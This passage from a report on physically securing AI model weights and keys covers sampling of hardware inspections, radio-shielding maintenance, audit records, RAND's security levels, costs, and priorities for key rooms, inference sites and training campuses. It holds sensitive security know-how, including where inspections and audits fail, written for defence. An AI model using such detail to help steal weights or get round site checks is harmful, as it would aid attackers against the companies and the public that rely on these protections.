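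If an attacker altered the whole production run, comparing a unit's X-ray with that of a reference unit won't reveal the change, because both units have it. An X-ray of a board also won't reveal a malicious change to the circuits inside a chip. Manufacturers substitute small components without telling customers, which causes false alarms.

After a part passes inspection, the owner can make later tampering visible. MIRI proposes casting the electronics of items such as power filters in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording the pattern, which an intruder would find very hard to reproduce. This does not reveal tampering that happened before the casting, such as at the factory.

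### What a sample can prove

Inspecting every unit thoroughly may be too slow, so owners inspect a random sample. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of units that someone has altered and n is the number inspected. If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, then P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that fewer than one unit in a hundred has an alteration the inspection can detect, but it doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the site is clean.

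The formula assumes that inspecting an altered unit always reveals the alteration. If inspection reveals it only with probability d, then p × d replaces p. When d is one half, inspecting 300 units gives only a 78 per cent chance of finding an altered one, and the sample has to double to 600 to restore the chance to 95 per cent.

| Share of units altered | Share of altered units an inspection catches | Inspections for a 95 per cent chance of a find |
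|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | All | 299 |
| 1 per cent | Half | 598 |
| 1 per cent | One in ten | 2,995 |
| 0.1 per cent | All | 2,995 |
| 0.1 per cent | Half | 5,990 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on misses being random. If an X-ray can't show a particular alteration, it will miss that alteration in every unit the owner inspects. Inspecting 300 units with two different methods may be better than inspecting 600 with one.

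Random sampling is a weak defence against an attacker who needs to alter only one machine, as a thief seeking an encryption key might. At a site with 10,000 units, a perfect inspection of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of finding a single altered one. A 95 per cent chance would require inspecting 9,500. If the inspection catches only half of altered units, checking all 10,000 gives a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is more useful for the international agreement that MIRI has in mind, because a cheating owner may need to alter many machines.

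The owner should therefore inspect every machine that handles keys or controls the network boundary, and a sample of the rest. The site's own staff should choose the sample after delivery, because a supplier who knows which units will be opened can make sure those are unaltered. Buying some equipment without revealing which site will receive it also makes it harder for an attacker to direct an altered unit there.

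### Wear, repairs and retesting

Radio shielding degrades after it passes testing, as the spring fingers on the doors bend and collect dirt and corrosion spreads under gaskets. NAVFAC calls for enough cleaning kits and door parts for two years, twice as many spare gaskets as the site has installed, and spares for a tenth of the filters. It also tests new doors for sag by hanging a 23-kilogram weight on each side of the open door, near its outer edge, for ten minutes. The clearance may not change by more than 2 millimetres.

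Repairs can create new leaks. A contractor who drills one hole for a sensor cable can make an expensive radio shield ineffective, and a pipe that plumbers have opened may let signals out until they close it. NAVFAC requires metal covers for large pipes during such work. Replacement equipment may also have indicator lights or a Wi-Fi radio that the old model didn't, so staff should update the inventory of lights and radios with every new model.

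No source gives a firm interval for retesting a shield. NSA's five-year requirement for attenuation assumes that the owner follows the maintenance schedule. SCIFs need an official review at least every five years and a self-inspection every year, but neither rule specifies a radio test. The facility and emissions rules in the SL5 draft set no interval. A busy AI hall needs more frequent checks, and this would be a reasonable start:

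| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every three months | Attenuation at each busy door, at two or three frequencies |
| Every year | All doors, vents and filters; sound seals; lights; a sweep for hidden devices |
| After any new hole or repair | The affected area, before protected work resumes |
| With each new generation of accelerator | Emissions, lights, built-in radios and filter loads |
| Every five years, or after major building work | The full acceptance test |

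A door that opens 40 times a day goes through about 3,650 cycles between quarterly tests. Staff should use the same test points each time and keep the readings. If a door's readings fall from 72 dB to 68 and then 64, it still passes a 60 dB minimum, but it will probably have no margin left by the next test. ASTM notes that staff may have to move racks to reach the walls for a full retest. A designer can avoid this by leaving a walkway between the racks and the shield.

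### What an auditor should ask to see

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a SCIF's security officer to keep the construction security plan, the TEMPEST evaluation, operating procedures, acceptance test results, and any reports from sweeps and self-inspections. The officer has to keep each self-inspection report only until the next self-inspection. A company should keep its self-inspection reports for the life of the site, since an auditor needs several years' results to see whether the same faults recur.

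| Ask to see | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Every reading from the shield test, with its frequency and location | A certificate with no readings |
| The approved test plan | A date later than the test, or no points on the floor and doors |
| Instrument calibration and the largest loss the equipment could measure | Claimed attenuation above that limit |
| Photographs of the walls before builders closed them | Pictures of finished surfaces only |
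| The register of cables entering the site | Unlabelled cables above the ceiling |
| Hardware inspection records | A sample that the supplier chose |
| Radio alarms and what staff did about them | No alarms, or hundreds with no follow-up |
| The log of faults and repairs | No failed test in several years |

NAVFAC refuses certificates of compliance that come without test data. Even when a certificate includes data, the data may come from a different room, because NSA lets contractors test a similar sample at the factory if they aren't assembling the enclosure on site. The auditor should check that the serial numbers, dates and location match the room being audited.

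An auditor can also check the contract for signs that a site complies only on paper. It may cite both ICD 705, which permits foil walls, and NSA 94-106, which the usual foil isn't meant to meet, according to In Compliance Magazine. If so, the auditor should ask which attenuation figure the builder tested. A weaker sign is a contract that dates NSA 94-106 to 1964. This error appears in NAVFAC's guide, apparently taken from the date of an older specification that NSA 94-106 replaced in 1994, and someone who repeats it has probably copied the reference without opening the document.

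Complete records can still be wrong, so the auditor should also choose a door and have the tester measure it on the spot. The auditor can also lift a few ceiling tiles and check the cables above them against the register. If the company asks for a week's notice of either check, the auditor should ask what work it plans to do before the check.

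## Choosing measures for a particular site: levels, costs and disagreements

Few sites need every measure described so far. An owner has to decide which attackers to plan for, what the building will hold, and how much the company's other defences already stop.

### What RAND asks of the building

RAND's 2024 report lists security measures for each of its five levels, and each level includes the measures below it. These are the main physical ones:

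| Level | Building and guards | Devices and emissions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly a cloud provider's guarded data centre | None listed |
| SL2 | Authorised people only; a log of visitors | None listed |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines; a search for intruders about every hour | A search for unauthorised devices about every month |
| SL4 | A separate room; guards and electronic systems on every route, so that no one or two people can enter without further approval | No view through windows and no thin wall shared with strangers; no phones or laptops nearby; microphones and Wi-Fi parts removed |
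| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone | SCIF-type protection; a check of every device about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables |

Emission controls first appear at SL4, where RAND asks for protection against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". Its examples all concern layout, so they cost little if the designer knows about them early. A cloud service that gives the company no separate room does not meet SL4.

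At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what Top Secret compartmented intelligence gets, but not for government accreditation. It refers builders to the SCIF specifications and advises them to consult government bodies about the rest. RAND gives a SCIF-like site as its example of full protection from TEMPEST attacks. But a site can meet the SCIF rules without a radio shield. The SL5 draft requires a shield around every Red Zone, so it goes further than RAND did.

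Two of RAND's SL5 figures need correcting before anyone uses them in a contract. One is the requirement that a tamperproof enclosure meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, which has only four levels.

The other figure is a limit of 50 GB a month on data leaving an isolated network. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight takes up 1,000 GB, so data equal to 60 per cent of its size could leave in a year. RAND suggests a limit of only 5 per cent a year for network connections at SL4. A thief who rounded the weights to 4 bits could take the whole model in ten months. The reviewers who approve each transfer ought to notice such a theft, but a limit set as a share of the model's size would be safer.

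A company can also choose different levels for different secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to research methods and gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The paper introduces emanation shielding only at the top two levels, so the company's research offices wouldn't need the same shielding as its machine hall.

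### Guidance at the end of 2026

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes how companies could now use proven technologies to build SL5 sites for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Designers would prove mathematically that the most critical parts behave correctly.

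These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so whether such sites are feasible still needs testing in a real building.

NIST's first draft on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), offers little help with construction because it covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a related initiative. The draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in government contracts. A company that hopes to sell to the government should expect the same of this one. A standard for SL3,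 which was on the agenda of NIST's July workshop, may matter to more companies than one for SL5.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends using NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems as a starting point until a dedicated standard exists, and recording where AI hardware needs something different. An owner could also use that record to set how much attenuation the walls must provide and how often to retest them.

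The White House accord of September 2026 covers independent audits and protections against unintended system access, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). It adds no building rules so far. The six companies that signed have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and none of the published deadlines concerns a physical measure, but a company could still ask its auditor to look at the shield tests and door logs.

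AI companies say little in public about their buildings. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it limits the outbound bandwidth of the systems that hold its weights. It has also published a paper on confidential computing, written with the security company Irregular, but the paper describes a design rather than a finished site. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside commentary, estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. RAND's emission controls begin one level higher, and no AI company appears to have announced a radio-shielded hall for its models.

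### How to compare costs

Published prices for SCIFs and shielding are a poor basis for a budget because some cover only bare panels, while others include doors, filters and tests. It is more useful to measure the surface to be shielded and ask bidders for a price per square metre that includes everything. The table shows how much each $1,000 per square metre adds to the total cost at three hypothetical sites.

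| | Key room | Inference site | Training campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed size | 5 × 4 × 3 m, using 5 kW | 16 racks in a room 12 × 10 × 4 m | 700 racks in a hall 100 m square, using 100 MW |
| Surface to shield | 94 m² | 416 m² | 23,000 m² |
| Cost for each $1,000 per m² | $94,000 | $416,000 | $23 million |
| Parts for MIRI's rack enclosures | Not needed | $70,000–300,000 | $3–13 million |
| One day's delay in opening | Up to that of the site it serves | About $30,000 | About $1.4 million |

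The last row comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100 MW US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. The daily figures assume that the loss grows steadily with the length of the delay and the site's power capacity.

At a large campus, delay can cost more than the shielding. The parts to enclose all 700 racks cost about as much as two to ten days of delay. A full acceptance test of a shielded hall could need 18,000 readings, and at five minutes per reading, one crew working around the clock would take two months. If the hall stood idle for that time, the delay would cost about $86 million. The owner should hire several crews and have them test each part of the shield as the builders finish it.

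At a small site, staff cost more than shielding. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs $438,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Shielding the key room would be a one-time cost of $282,000, even at $3,000 per square metre.

### A small room for keys and stored weights

Emission controls are easiest to justify in a key room. Almost any leak is fast enough to carry a 256-bit key, and the room is small enough to shield properly. It is also practical for the owner to inspect every machine in it.

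The power supply is much easier to protect than an AI hall's. A 5 kW load draws about 21 amps at 240 volts, so the filter can be far smaller. A heater that draws more power whenever the computers draw less could hide the slow changes in load that a filter lets through. Even at full power all year, a 5 kW heater would cost about $4,400 to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Stored weights need different protection from keys. A drive that is switched off emits nothing, so the threat is that someone will carry it away. A trillion-parameter model can fit on one drive, which belongs in a safe that no one person can open. The room should be deep inside a building that already has guards, which gives it distance from the outside and avoids paying for a separate guard post.

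### A single inference site

Radio shielding does little to protect the weights at a site that serves the public until the owner controls what leaves over the network. Eight racks might need 10 Mbit/s to send text, and a radio leak of 100 kbit/s would add only 1 per cent to that. The owner should therefore spend first on checking and limiting the network output. RAND's secure inference design does this by restricting connections, which suits a few government users much better than millions of customers.

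In a shared data centre, the main physical threat may come from other tenants. Shah and Feldman (2026), in the US publication Lawfare, warn that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centres, where an attacker could plant a spying device nearby or alter hardware. A tenant should insist on a separate room with full-height walls and find out who rents the space above and below.

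The tenant can then run one rack and measure its emissions from the other side of each wall. If the signal is strong there, enclosing each group of racks is a better investment than shielding the landlord's room, because the tenant can take the enclosures when the lease ends.

### A very large training campus

The operator of a training campus can buy enough land to keep outsiders far from the building, and can set a low cap on outbound data because the site serves no customers. The main disadvantage is the cost of shielding such a large hall.

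A sensible compromise for the campus is to build a fully protected key room from the start and leave space around the racks for shielded enclosures that the owner may add later.

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a training run saves so that it can restart after a failure, need as much protection as the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage locations as highly privileged systems. If the storage is in another building, that building needs the same guards and access rules as the hall.

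| Measure | Key room | Inference site | Training campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Deep inside a guarded building | Whatever the lease allows | Buy it with the land |
| Radio shield | Build it at the start | Measure first, then enclose groups of racks if necessary | Leave space; shield the key room |
| Power | Filter the supply and steady the load | Fit filters with any enclosure | Filter the machines that hold keys |
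| Cooling | Air, through honeycomb | Ground the pipes | Ground the pipes |
| Speech | Ban sensitive talk | Ban sensitive talk | Soundproof the staff rooms only |
| Lights | Disconnect them | Cover them if neighbours can see in | Disconnect them on machines that hold keys |
| Hardware inspection | Every machine | Every machine that holds keys or controls the network boundary; a sample of the rest | As for the inference site |

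### Has the case against TEMPEST spending changed?

The best-known official criticism of emission controls is in *Redefining Security*, a 1994 report by the Joint Security Commission, which the US defence secretary and the director of central intelligence had set up. The report cited a review suggesting that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a weakness that foreign spies were very unlikely to exploit inside the United States. It recommended using domestic TEMPEST measures only in response to specific evidence of a threat, and with the approval of the head of the department or agency.

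The reasoning was that a foreign government was unlikely to risk such an operation on ground it didn't control, and that the work required expertise, a position close to the target and a lot of time. Parts of this argument are now weaker. A foreign company can rent the room next door, and researchers have recovered model architectures with a receiver that fits in a backpack. Spies also have more reason to try radio attacks on a site isolated from the internet.

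The point about time still holds for weights, which nobody has shown a practical way to steal by radio from a distance. But unlike a government agency, a private AI company usually can't ask intelligence services whether anyone is listening, a problem the commission didn't need to consider. The company's best substitute is to measure the signals that escape from its own site.

### Should network intrusion and insiders come first?

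There is strong evidence that people are an easier route into a company than radio waves. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staff procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Radio shielding would not have prevented this breach, though unauthorised use of a model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights.

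How much this matters for shielding depends on how good the other defences are. Suppose a site has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its model through the network, 8 per cent through insiders and 1 per cent through emissions. If the three are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.99 ≈ 18.0 per cent

Perfect emission controls would reduce this only to 17.2 per cent. But if the company first cut the network and insider risks to 1 per cent each, the total would be about 3 per cent, and the same controls would cut that by a third. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why shielding can be a waste of money at SL2 and reasonable at SL5.

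The case for putting emission controls last would weaken if someone recovered weights from a working data-centre accelerator through a wall, or if investigators found malware transmitting by radio from an isolated AI network. A lack of known cases is weaker evidence against such attacks than it seems, because many national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states. There would be good reason to spend less on emission controls if tests at several working data halls showed that a receiver at the boundary couldn't detect even software written to transmit.

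### Does shielding have to be planned years ahead?

IAPS argues that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might eventually need the top levels to plan their buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks now, even if completing them takes years.

This argument is convincing for the land and the structure. An owner can't easily move a hall away from a road, raise a ceiling or make room for large filters once the racks are running. It is less convincing for the metal shielding, because MIRI's enclosure is designed to go around racks already in place.

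Nobody has built that enclosure, so a trial in a working hall would do most to settle the question. It should measure both the attenuation and how long the racks were switched off. At a 100 MW campus, a ten-day shutdown would cost about as much as the highest estimate for the enclosure's parts. If a crew could work on one group of racks while the rest kept running, there would be much less reason to install shielding in advance.

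RAND's advice falls between these positions. It recommends putting mature versions of one level's measures in place before paying for the next level's, but starting early on any that would take too long to put off.

### Can any site stop a determined state?

Some experts doubt that any site could keep out a state that made stealing its weights a top priority. RAND's list of attack routes includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which no shielded rack would stop. RAND also warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A sceptic could add that SL5 might fail as a standard because few companies would accept the isolation it demands.

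These are good reasons not to promise complete protection, but a defence that only delays a thief still has value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a thief delayed by two years would get a model that rivals could by then match with an eighth of the original computing power. A harder target also forces the attacker to use more people and equipment, which gives the owner more chances to notice.

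A realistic exercise would be the best evidence. The owner of a finished SL5 site could hire former intelligence officers and give them a large budget, several months and help from an insider. If they got the weights out quickly, the sceptics would have a strong case. Repeated failures by different teams would weaken that case, though a state could have methods that the teams lacked. A few years without a known breach would be weak evidence of security, because RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

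### An order of work for a limited budget

The table lists the work in an order that suits most sites. Some early steps are cheap, but they come first because the chance to take them soon passes.

| Step | Why it comes here | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the land or room, and check the neighbours | Distance is very hard to add later | No |
| 2. Draw in space for filters, vestibules, enclosures and a walkway inside the outer walls | Lines on a drawing cost far less than moving racks | No |
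| 3. Supervise the builders and photograph the walls before they close | A device inside a finished wall is hard to find | No |
| 4. Set up guards, locked doors, staff vetting and a ban on phones | People are the easiest route in | Not past the arrival of the weights |
| 5. Cap outbound data and keep keys away from the host computers | The network is the fastest route out | Not past the arrival of the weights |
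| 6. Inspect every machine that will hold keys or control the network boundary | One altered machine can be enough | Not past installation |
| 7. Shield and filter the key room | Slow leaks can carry keys | Briefly, if the keys stay at another secure site |
| 8. Measure emissions from the first working racks | The results show whether the hall needs more protection | Until the first racks run |
| 9. Enclose and filter groups of racks | This is worth paying for only if the measurements or the neighbours justify it | Yes, if step 2 left room |
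| 10. Shield the whole hall | It costs the most and adds the least once the other steps are in place | Yes, perhaps indefinitely |

Covering lights and removing unused radios cost so little that staff can do both whenever they install a machine. Soundproofing belongs in step 2 if the site has offices where people discuss research, because the walls and doors have to be built correctly from the start.

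If the money runs out after step 6, the owner should keep the keys at another secure site and hold back the most valuable models until the key room is ready. If it runs out after step 8, the owner will at least know how strong the remaining leak is and can decide whether the next model is valuable enough to justify step 9.
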